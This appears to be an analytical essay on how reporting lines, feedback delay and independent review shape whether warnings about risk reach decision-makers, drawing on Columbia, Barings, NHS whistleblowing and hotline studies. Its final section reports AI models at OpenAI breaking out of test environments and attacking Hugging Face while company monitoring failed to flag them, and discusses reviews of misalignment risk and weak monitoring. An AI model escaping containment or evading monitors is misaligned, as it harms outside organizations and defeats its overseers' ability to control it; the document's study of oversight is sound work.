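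Quick feedback can even make people confidently wrong. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease. Professionals can also become overconfident when they get good feedback on short-term judgments and apply the same knowledge to long-term ones. So the pump engineer's sense that the fault will get worse as batteries age deserves trust if she has watched similar alarms age, but she may be too sure of herself if she spent her ten years testing new ones.

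The table compares six fields. The delays are rough, and the last column combines very different kinds of evidence.

| Field | Usual delay | How often results come | Can people trace them to a decision? | What is known about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Hours to days | Daily | Yes | Forecasters do well on temperature and rain, less well on hail |
| Aviation | Seconds for many pilot errors, years for some maintenance faults | Every flight, though accidents are rare | Usually, with flight recorders and investigators | Pilots volunteer many reports, but nobody knows how many incidents they leave out |
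| Hospitals | Minutes for some drug errors, years for a missed cancer | Daily | Often not, since patients are already ill | Hospitals' own systems missed about half of the harm that federal reviewers found |
| Trading | Seconds to days for many trades | Constantly | Yes, if someone other than the trader keeps the records | Some traders have hidden huge losses for years |
| Bank lending | Months | With each repayment | Partly, since careful lenders also have bad luck | Ratings help predict default, but officers in Argentina withheld bad news until a successor was due |
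| Asbestos | Usually decades | Once per victim | Rarely to one decision, since workers change jobs | Lawsuits uncovered letters in which executives discussed keeping the danger quiet |

Weather forecasting and asbestos fit McEntire's claim well. Trading should have one of the best records in the table if speed were enough.

### Quick results and false reports

Starting in 1992, Nick Leeson, who traded in Singapore for the British bank Barings, hid his losses in an account meant for correcting errors. The losses had reached £827 million by the time they destroyed the bank in February 1995. Toshihide Iguchi hid about $1.1 billion in bond losses at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank for eleven years, until he confessed in a letter to the bank's president. Both men traded in markets with publicly available, up-to-date prices, but they also controlled the records of their own trades, so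 their superiors didn't know which prices to check.

McEntire could fairly reply that these traders didn't work under fast feedback, since their superiors couldn't see the losses. But this would weaken his prediction, because a trading desk would then have fast feedback only if somebody independent kept its books, and the independent bookkeeping might be the main reason for honest reports. Evidence from the Argentine loan officers supports this interpretation. Their ratings became more accurate as a successor's arrival drew nearer, although their borrowers were not defaulting any sooner.

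Fast results can also give people a reason to lie. A trader who loses money may want to hide the loss, and may make a larger bet the next day to win it back. But a few notorious frauds are not enough to judge how accurately ordinary trading desks report. Most banks have separate staff who check traders' records against those of the other party to each trade, and they probably catch many false entries within days.

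Wells Fargo's staff learned quickly from sales results, which arrived well before evidence of harm to customers. Branches tracked sales daily. In McEntire's account, employees who missed their quotas lost their jobs, while managers who met them were promoted and held up as examples. New employees quickly learned that sales numbers mattered more than the ethics training. But customers could go years without noticing an account they had never asked for.

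Suppose one in five new accounts at a branch is unauthorized, and only 1 percent of the affected customers complain within a year. A branch that opens 1,000 accounts will report 1,000 sales and receive two complaints, which a manager can easily blame on one bad employee. But if someone from another department called 20 new customers and asked whether they had wanted their accounts, there would be a 99 percent chance of finding at least one who hadn't. By asking customers directly, a company can sometimes learn of a problem in days rather than years.

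In a hospital, a wrong dose may show its effects within an hour, but a junior nurse who fears her manager may still not report it. The units in Edmondson's study presumably saw the effects of drug errors about equally fast, so delay can't explain much of the tenfold difference in their recorded error rates. Quick harm may even discourage reporting, because everyone can see who was on duty.

### Near misses as early results

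Near-miss reporting lets a company learn about a hazard before anyone gets hurt. Suppose hospitals have 12 silent pump alarms a year, and one in 60 of them injures a patient. On average, the first injury would occur after five years, but the pump company would receive its first report after only four months if hospital staff reported even a quarter of the silent alarms. The United crew's narrow escape near Dulles airport could have warned TWA's pilots in the same way.

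Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that people in organizations often count near misses as successes and feel safer after them. In their research, students and NASA staff rated managers whose projects had escaped failure by luck much like managers whose projects had succeeded, and a company that judges managers this way will promote some of them for being lucky.

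Expertise doesn't seem to stop near misses from making people less cautious. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research on floods and hurricanes in which both risk professionals and the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. The American Industrial Hygiene Association's *interpreting near misses* concludes that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and that most people see them as false alarms.

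The reassurance is partly reasonable. In an invented example, the division head thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the alarm design is faulty. On any one ward, a faulty design has a 50 percent chance of producing a silent alarm in a year, and a sound design has a 1 percent chance. She also thinks nurses are equally likely to catch 95 percent of silent alarms or only 50 percent. Then she learns that an alarm stayed silent on one ward and a nurse caught it. She should raise her estimate of the chance that the nurses are the more reliable kind from 50 to 66 percent, but she should also raise her estimate of the chance that the design is faulty from 10 to 85 percent. Together, these changes raise the estimated risk of an uncaught failure on that ward in the coming year from 1.6 to 8.7 percent.

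If she had already been certain that the design was faulty, the same report would rightly have reassured her a little, because she would have learned something new only about the nurses. This may partly explain why NASA's managers, who had known about the O-ring erosion for years, took comfort from each safe flight.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that the way people interpret a near miss also affects whether they go on to take more risks. In an article on PreventionWeb, near-miss researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, which make a system look strong, from "vulnerable" ones, which make it look weak. The same silent alarm can be reported as resilient ("nurse noticed the fault, no harm to patient") or as vulnerable (the patient went without medication until a nurse happened to walk in). A reporting form could push people toward the second description by including a question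 about what would have happened if nobody had been in the room.

Leaders may be able to help too. *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) reports on a study of NASA's safety climate, coauthored by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, in which people recognized more near misses when the agency emphasized a project's significance. But a manager who stresses the importance of a launch may also make people more afraid to delay it.

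Some hazards never produce a recognizable near miss. A worker who breathes in asbestos feels nothing at the time, and his employer can only measure the dust. For risks like this, a company can try to imagine the failure in advance. Kahneman and Klein recommend Klein's "premortem", in which a team describes its plan, imagines that it has ended in disaster, and spends two minutes writing down the reasons. Everyone then reads out a reason, starting with the leader. The method draws on a finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain, and it makes it acceptable to voice doubts they might otherwise suppress. A premortem can bring out what people already suspect, but the company still needs data on, for example, how batteries age.

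### What else fast fields have in common

Fields with quick results often have other features that encourage accurate reports. Aviation has flight recorders, independent accident investigators and legal protection for many pilots who report their own mistakes. Pilots and firefighters also face the dangers they report. Kahneman and Klein suggest that personal risk may be one reason the experts Klein studied seem less prone to overconfidence. A weather forecaster usually gains little from predicting sunshine and cannot influence the measurements used to check the forecast.

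The asbestos industry differed from airlines in more than the long delay before harm appeared. Manufacturers had much to lose from honest reports, and the workers at risk had little power over the companies. Executives might have concealed a danger that killed people within a year for the same reasons, though probably not for as long. Comparing the two industries therefore can't show how much of the difference in reporting comes from how quickly consequences arrive.

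A better study would compare risks inside one organization whose consequences arrive sooner or later. Researchers could ask nurses at a hospital confidentially which errors they had noticed, then check whether the nurses had officially reported a larger share of the errors with immediate effects. The nurses would have the same managers and legal protection for both kinds of error. Errors with immediate effects may also do more serious harm, so the researchers would have to compare errors of similar severity.

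The pump company could run a cleaner test by varying the delay itself. It could randomly assign product teams to three groups. The first would get early results from artificially aged batteries, with no copy to anyone else. The second would get the same kind of results, with a copy to the division head. The third would get no results until the pumps had aged in use. If the first two groups both reported the risk more accurately than the third, the teams' main problem was probably that they hadn't known about it. If only the second group improved, its teams were probably responding to the threat of exposure, and faster information alone would not have made them more honest. Because the company could not ethically let patients use a pump it knew was faulty, it would need to send any dangerous result to an outside safety board immediately, without telling the teams beforehand.

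## Are decision-makers uninformed, or informed and unmoved?

An outside safety board protects patients only if it acts on the results a company sends it. The arguments about coupling, layers and delay mostly depend on the assumption that people make better decisions when they get better risk information. Nekovee and Pinto (2017) make a similar assumption in *Modelling the Impact of Organizational Structure and Whistle-Blowers on Intra-Organizational Corruption Contagion*, which simulates how corruption spreads through a company of about 1,000 people. In the simulation, whistleblowers can contain corruption even if they make up only 5 percent of the staff, because the company immediately removes anyone they report. Nekovee and Pinto acknowledge that whistleblowing is never this effective in reality. American hospitals, for instance, often didn't investigate even the harm they had recorded.

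A new reporting line may help if decision-makers don't know about a risk, but it probably won't if they know and carry on anyway. Even after a long investigation, it can be hard to tell which happened.

### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its left wing. Engineers found the strike on launch film the next day. The strike was larger than any they had seen before, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for such images.

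| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing the film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | In person |
| January 21 | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | By phone |
| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the engineers analyzing the strike | Paul Shack, manager of the shuttle engineering office | By e-mail |

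Rocha's team sent its request for pictures through its own engineering division instead of the usual mission channel, partly because mission managers had given the team little guidance. As a result, managers thought the engineers would like to have the pictures but the flight didn't need them.

Hale and Austin both contacted the military. On January 22, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, but she never asked the engineers who were analyzing the strike. The managers said no, and she stopped the request within 90 minutes of Hale's call.

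Those engineers thought she had considered their request and turned it down. They also heard that they had to show a "mandatory need" to get pictures, which they couldn't do without the pictures. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but didn't send it, because he didn't want to bypass his managers. The next day, someone from mission operations offered to pursue the request by another route. Rocha declined, because the same program managers would still have to support it. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

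### What the shuttle managers knew

Ham has said publicly that she didn't know Rocha's team wanted pictures. But she knew about the foam strike, and she doubted NASA's reasons for treating foam as harmless. On January 21 she called NASA's case for flying again after an earlier foam loss "lousy". The next day she asked whether foam was too light to endanger the shuttle. Austin replied "NO" and explained that foam damage could lead to structural failure during re-entry. By then she had stopped the request for pictures, and nobody on her team revived it.

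Ham also heard reassurances. A tile expert whom managers trusted told them to expect only routine repairs, but he wasn't an expert on the carbon panels along the wing's front edge, which the foam may have hit. On January 24, Rocha's team reported that its analysis showed no threat to the flight. The engineers stressed how uncertain this was, because they had used a computer model on debris about 400 times larger than the pieces used to test it. Ham's team got a three-minute version of the engineers' 40-minute briefing. The short version mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

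Managers had reasons for not wanting pictures. According to notes the board obtained, Ham said that they couldn't do anything about damage even if they saw it. Managers also expected the images to be poor, and Ham worried that turning the shuttle would interrupt experiments. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do, and the board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether it could have saved the crew. NASA found that if managers had known of catastrophic damage before the seventh day of the flight, it might have had Atlantis ready by February 10, five days before Columbia's supplies would have run out. The board called a rescue challenging but feasible.

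Ham may therefore not have known about the engineers' request, but she had been told about the danger. The board blames managers for part of their ignorance because they neither asked nor listened. Rocha stopped pressing for pictures because he thought management had made up its mind. An investigator who looked only at which messages reached Ham might conclude that the engineers had failed to speak up.

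A bypass channel might not have helped. A safety manager at NASA headquarters raised the idea of getting pictures from the military with the agency's highest-ranking safety official, who left the matter to the shuttle managers. The board found that safety staff depended on the shuttle program for their funding. It proposed an independent engineering authority, paid for by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and have sole power to waive technical standards.

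The board's proposal would have changed who held power as well as who received information. An independent authority could have declared the foam strike an anomaly even if Ham disagreed, but it might also have believed the same tile expert.

### When the messenger matters more than the message

Researchers who study failing computer projects call it the "deaf effect" when managers hear that a project is in trouble and carry on anyway. In an experiment in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2007), 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems. They had to decide whether to launch the system or hold it for more testing. Cuellar varied how credible the reporter was and whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job. Both affected how relevant the students thought the warning was, and those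 who found it relevant were more willing to change course. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014) similarly reports that people ignored bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose job didn't include reporting it.

Decision-makers can reasonably discount warnings from some messengers. Suppose the division head of the infusion-pump company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a design is faulty. Her best tester warns her about 80 percent of faulty designs and 5 percent of sound ones, so a warning from him should raise her estimate to 46 percent. A sales representative warns her about 40 percent of faulty designs and 20 percent of sound ones, so his warning should raise it only to about 10 percent. But if the representative had watched the pump's alarm fail at a hospital, she would be wrong to discount his warning because of his job.

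Credibility may not be enough if managers see the messenger as an enemy. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, argue that managers are more likely to listen to someone they regard as a partner. In a later exercise, 88 American managers were more willing to continue a troubled project if the scenario presented the auditor who warned them as an opponent, and 170 students at two Belgian universities did the same. However, participants were told explicitly that the opponent was not to be trusted, so they had little reason to trust him.

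These exercises put nobody's career or safety at risk, so they can't show how often real managers ignore warnings. But they suggest a drawback of decoupling. Engineers may speak more freely to a separate safety office, but the managers who have to act on its warnings may come to see it as an opponent.

### When colleagues keep quiet

Managers may also judge a warning by how many people support it. Public inquiries have repeatedly found that trusts, the organizations that run hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), rejected warnings from their staff. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each of a whistleblower's colleagues privately has some idea how serious the reported problem is and decides whether to back the report. The trust's managers can't see the problem directly, so they investigate only if enough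 colleagues back the report. A colleague who gives evidence invites questions about her own conduct, especially if the problem is widespread, so she may stay silent even if she believes the report.

In an invented example, a problem's severity ranges from 0 to 10. If managers investigate a report, a nurse who supported it gains credit equal to the severity, but loses 1 point in time and trouble and 4 points because investigators examine her own work. If managers reject the report, she ends up 2 points worse off than if she had stayed silent. Managers investigate when at least half the staff support a report. In the model, a nurse who is just undecided considers every level of support from the others equally likely, so she sees a 50 percent chance of an investigation. Her expected gain and loss balance at a severity of 7, so nurses will stay silent about anything less serious.

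| Support managers require | Scrutiny of witnesses | Severity at which nurses give support |
|---|---|---|
| Half the staff | Costs 4 points | 7 |
| Half the staff | Costs nothing | 3 |
| Three-quarters of the staff | Costs 4 points | 11, so never |

Protecting the whistleblower's job changes none of these figures. Ercole concludes that such protection can bring in more reports without getting more of them accepted. Reporting always takes some effort in the model, so the extra reports would have to come from people who see at least a small chance of success.

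Managers in the model treat a lack of support as evidence against the report. If they realized that frightened colleagues would stay silent whether or not the report was true, they should learn nothing from the silence. They would still reject the report, because Ercole assumes that, with only the report to go on, the trust expects an investigation to cost more than it would gain. The trust would then be making a reasoned decision on poor information, which doesn't fit neatly under either "uninformed" or "informed and unmoved".

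Changes of management can make this worse. A report may be recorded as "unsubstantiated" with no note of whether anyone investigated it. Suppose a new manager thinks his hospital is equally likely to be one where 80 percent of reports are genuine or one where 20 percent are, and that trusts properly investigate half of all reports. He finds five "unsubstantiated" reports on file. He should now think there is a 12 percent chance that his hospital is the 80 percent kind, and a 27 percent chance that the next report is genuine, down from 50. But if his predecessor investigated none of the five, the new manager has lowered his estimates for no good reason, a mistake his predecessor would have avoided because he knew he hadn't investigated.

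Ercole suggests publishing what happened to past reports at each trust and offering an amnesty to colleagues who give evidence, based on the leniency given to members of price-fixing cartels who confess. The model's numbers have no data behind them, and one of its examples fits it poorly. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, several consultants together raised the alarm about deaths of newborn babies, and executives made them apologize in writing to the nurse they had reported. Silence among colleagues therefore can't be the whole explanation.

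### What hotlines achieve

Many companies have hotlines that let employees report problems without going through their manager. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, they found that companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, which covers a 2018 version of the study, adds that companies had fewer lawsuits when reports were more detailed and managers followed up more often.

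In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) argue that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems, much as Edmondson argued about hospital units. They compare internal reporting to a teenager bringing problems to the family dinner table.

In a hypothetical example, one company has 100 problems, and employees report 60 of them. Another has 60 problems, and employees report 12. If both fix everything they hear about, the first company will have 40 problems left and the second 48. The first company started with more problems and received five times as many reports, but it has fewer left that could end in court. This depends on the company acting on the reports. If the first company fixes only 15 of the 60 reported problems, it will have 85 left.

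The study is large, but it doesn't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and treat people fairly enough to avoid being sued. Most of the reports also weren't about the kind of risk a test engineer finds. Welch told the compliance lawyer Tom Fox that the largest number concerned human resources. A hotline that settles disputes over harassment or pay could reduce lawsuits even if nobody used it to report a faulty product.

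Soltes notes in *The Difficulty of Being Good* that some companies' compliance programs exist only on paper. A hotline in such a program can do harm if directors take a lack of reports to mean that nothing is wrong. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of reporting systems in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, and warns that such systems can make matters worse. Wells Fargo's ethics hotline brought in complaints but did not stop the unauthorized accounts.

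### Good reasons not to act

A decision-maker who ignores a warning may have too many to deal with. If a division head receives 300 warnings a year and each takes two days to look into, she would need 600 days to investigate them all. If only three are real, she could dismiss every warning and be right 99 percent of the time. She would also have little reason to doubt her judgment until one of the three real risks hurt somebody.

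A division head who reads a warning carefully may still reasonably decide against stopping shipments. Suppose she thinks the alarm has a 2 percent chance of being faulty. Stopping would cost $2 million, and shipping a faulty alarm would do $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $1 million, which is less than the cost of stopping, so on these figures she should ship. An engineer who agrees about the 2 percent but puts the harm at $500 million should want to stop. More information about the alarm won't settle this, because they disagree about how much harm to accept. The division head also has a conflict of interest if patients bear most of the harm and her company bears the cost of stopping.

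But checking for a fault may be worthwhile even when stopping is not. If a $50,000 test would reliably reveal the fault, the division head should run it even by her own figures, because it has a 2 percent chance of saving $48 million, which is worth $960,000 on average. Columbia's managers faced a similar choice. The engineers were asking them to get a better look at the wing, not to end the mission.

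Lack of time is also a weak excuse in that case. NASA's rules required the mission management team to meet every day, but it met only five times in 16 days. At its meeting on January 21, it discussed a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before the foam.

### A test from the records

An investigator can learn a good deal by asking whether there was a dated warning, who read it, and whether the decision-maker gave a reason for what she did. Different answers suggest different problems and remedies.

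| What the records show | Likely problem | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sent a warning, though somebody knew | Silence | Protection for reporters, or a bypass channel |
| A dated warning stopped below the decision-maker | Loss on the way up | Fewer people who can stop a warning |
| She read it and gave no reason for carrying on | Deafness or overload | A duty to answer in writing, and help with sorting |
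| She gave a reason she could easily have found to be wrong | Unwillingness to look | Someone else with the power to order a check |
| She gave a reason that fitted the evidence at the time | Disagreement about risk, or bad luck | An agreed limit on acceptable risk |

More than one row can apply to the same accident. Rocha's request of January 21 reached his own managers, but no record shows that it reached Ham, which suggests it was lost on the way up. Austin's answer about the danger of foam went directly to Ham. Her stated reason for not wanting pictures was that nothing could be done about any damage, but nobody had checked whether that was true.

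These answers can mislead. An executive who opened an e-mail may not have understood it, and one who wants to avoid blame may insist on hearing bad news only in person, so that there is no written record. Minutes can leave out the most important discussion, as NASA's did. People can also write replies without thinking, so a company that requires replies may get hundreds of identical ones.

The pump company would also need to look at warnings that were not followed by harm, which an inquiry after a disaster may not cover. Each year it could pick 50 warnings at random, including some about products that turned out to be safe, and trace how far each one got and what answer it received. If most stopped below the division head, changing the reporting lines might help. If most reached her and she rarely answered, another channel would mainly add to the warnings she ignores. The company should also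 record whether anyone investigated each warning, so that a new manager doesn't take "unsubstantiated" to mean false.

A sample of warnings leaves out concerns that engineers never reported. The company could have an outsider ask engineers in confidence what they kept to themselves and why. An engineer who stayed quiet because she feared for her job needs protection. If she gave up because her last three warnings went unanswered, she has the same problem as Rocha, and the company would do better to start with the managers who didn't answer her.

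## Reporting lines and outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

An engineer may give up when nobody answers her warnings, and some answers can also discourage her. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two OpenAI employees who told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring tests of its newest models. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time.

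No study has yet measured how organizational structure affects risk reporting at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any other leading AI developer. The evidence consists of company policies, press reports that rely heavily on unnamed staff, and a growing number of outside reviews. These sources show how warnings are supposed to reach decision-makers and a few cases where something seems to have gone wrong, but they can't show how many warnings reached the right person and led to a fix that was never made public.

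### Who assesses risk and who can overrule them

All three companies have published policies on how they judge whether a model is dangerous. The table describes the versions in force during 2025, and the companies have revised some of these rules since.

| Policy | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | What reaches the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Staff, then a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees | The chief executive or someone he names | A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions |
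| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy | The decision and the report behind it |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Staff | Internal councils, such as one on the safety of very advanced AI | The framework sets out no route to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent |

On paper, these reporting lines are short. A test result at OpenAI can reach the board through the advisory group and the chief executive. The pump engineer's warning has to pass through one more layer than that to reach her division head. Google DeepMind's researchers are probably further from their board, since they work for one part of a very large company.

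The bigger weakness is evaluation coupling, meaning that the people who assess the risk work for the people who want to release the model. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can reject its advice. Anthropic let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and had a separate route to the board for complaints about the officer. These channels protect someone who reports a breach, but they do less for someone whose honest assessment is inconvenient, because everyone knows who wrote it.

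The assessments also come from inside the company. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had four authors and two other named internal reviewers. Colleagues can catch mistakes in an argument, but they have the same employer as the people who made it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's AI model. Claude may be good at spotting gaps in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

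Written policies may not show who makes everyday decisions. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's account of the New York Times article (2026), OpenAI employees said that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey make many of the everyday security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman is not deeply involved. A complaint about how a test is running may therefore never reach a panel that meets to judge finished models.

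### A warning about test monitoring

The two OpenAI employees sent their e-mails months before the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked organizations including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests well enough to judge how advanced the models were or to keep them secure. They told the newspaper that executives added no security measures in response.

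The warning went straight to top executives, without passing through layers of management. Fear of their bosses didn't keep the employees quiet, although they did ask the newspaper not to name them. A dated warning reached the decision-makers, so by that test this was a case of disregard rather than silence. The executives' stated reason was about the release date and, as far as anyone has reported, didn't address whether the employees were right.

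Later events seem to support the warning. Gioino (2026) writes in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack showed that the company's monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many equally worried messages executives received about tests that ended safely.

OpenAI disputes that it neglects such concerns. According to Yang Liang's account of the article for the Chinese site DoNews (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously, has dedicated channels for raising concerns, and acts promptly when outside researchers report security flaws. He also said OpenAI needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI research.

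Some outside researchers who had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages gave the newspaper a different account. They said the company at first disregarded their reports. These researchers did not report to anyone at OpenAI or depend on it for promotion. If their account is right, the company sometimes failed to respond even when evaluation coupling could not have softened the message.

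### Three dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records of the attack together.

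Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI models' written reasoning readable by human monitors. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to use an executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive e-mail by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press about models that would be harder to monitor.

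OpenAI says it dismissed the employees because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Korbak wrote that he was told, by phone or in person but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. METR declined to comment.

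Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published the evidence behind the dismissals. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety staff, but it could also use a secrecy rule to get rid of critics. The public facts fit either account.

The effect of OpenAI's three dismissals on other staff may depend less on whether they were justified than on whether the rules are clear. Suppose a researcher talks to an outside evaluator once a week and thinks each conversation carries a 1 percent chance of breaking a rule that is unclear to her. By her estimate, she has a 39 percent chance of breaking it at least once in 50 conversations. She may well stop talking to the evaluator, even if she believes OpenAI had good reason to dismiss her colleagues. If the company tells her exactly what she may share, she can keep talking whether or not the dismissals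 were fair.

The three former employees asked for such rules, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but the two sides disagree about whether clear rules already existed. Balesni's account suggests that asking a manager first may not be enough protection, though OpenAI might answer that his managers didn't know everything he had shared.

### Worries about unreleased models

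More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios for Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026). They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could find a technical solution, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

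"Out of touch" could mean that executives don't know about the risks or that they know but weigh them differently. Their public statements suggest that they know about the risks in general. Altman has praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for pacing the development of the most advanced models. They may still lack details that would change a particular decision, such as what a model did in a recent test.

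OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work. If these statements are accurate, at least some concerns have affected decisions. Two dozen sources also can't show how common the worry is among thousands of employees, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues.

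A model can still be dangerous when it is used only inside the company, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged, and fewer outsiders may examine it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Gioino and other reporters that companies sometimes run internal models before much safety testing and without safeguards. Employees are then almost the only people who can see a problem, so it matters more whether they speak up.

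### What outside evaluators see

AI companies have begun to let in outside evaluators, who don't depend on them for promotion. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies still decide what evaluators may see. Anthropic's terms changed considerably during the autumn, as the table shows.

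| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part, but made no redactions |
| Review of the August report's section on automated research, November | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
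| Team inside the company, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | No veto, but can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand |

The October review shows why it matters who reads the full report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They trusted Anthropic's safeguards and training less, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

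The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since details of weak monitoring could help an attacker. But even a careful reader of the public version would have been too reassured. The reviewers could warn the public that the monitoring was weaker than it appeared without revealing the examples.

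The reviewers had access only to Anthropic's report, so they couldn't find a problem that its writers had missed or left out. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found a simple presentation error in Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used a model and counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR also objected to the small size of the survey. In a hypothetical example, if 18 percent of all staff thought the model could replace a researcher, there would still be a 5 percent chance that none of 15 randomly chosen employees thought so. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, though METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence. It expected Anthropic to change the public report. This is one of the clearest cases of an outside reviewer improving how an AI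 company describes a risk.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, after it had gained much more access. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It is useful for a board to hear this from someone who did not write the Risk Report.

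### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Under the new arrangement, six METR researchers have company laptops and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to Dmytro Syzov of the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

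Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. An evaluator with that much business at stake has reason to be lenient, as did the factory auditors in Gujarat before a central pool paid them. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet. Standards for what evaluators inside a company may see or must report didn't exist either.

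In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

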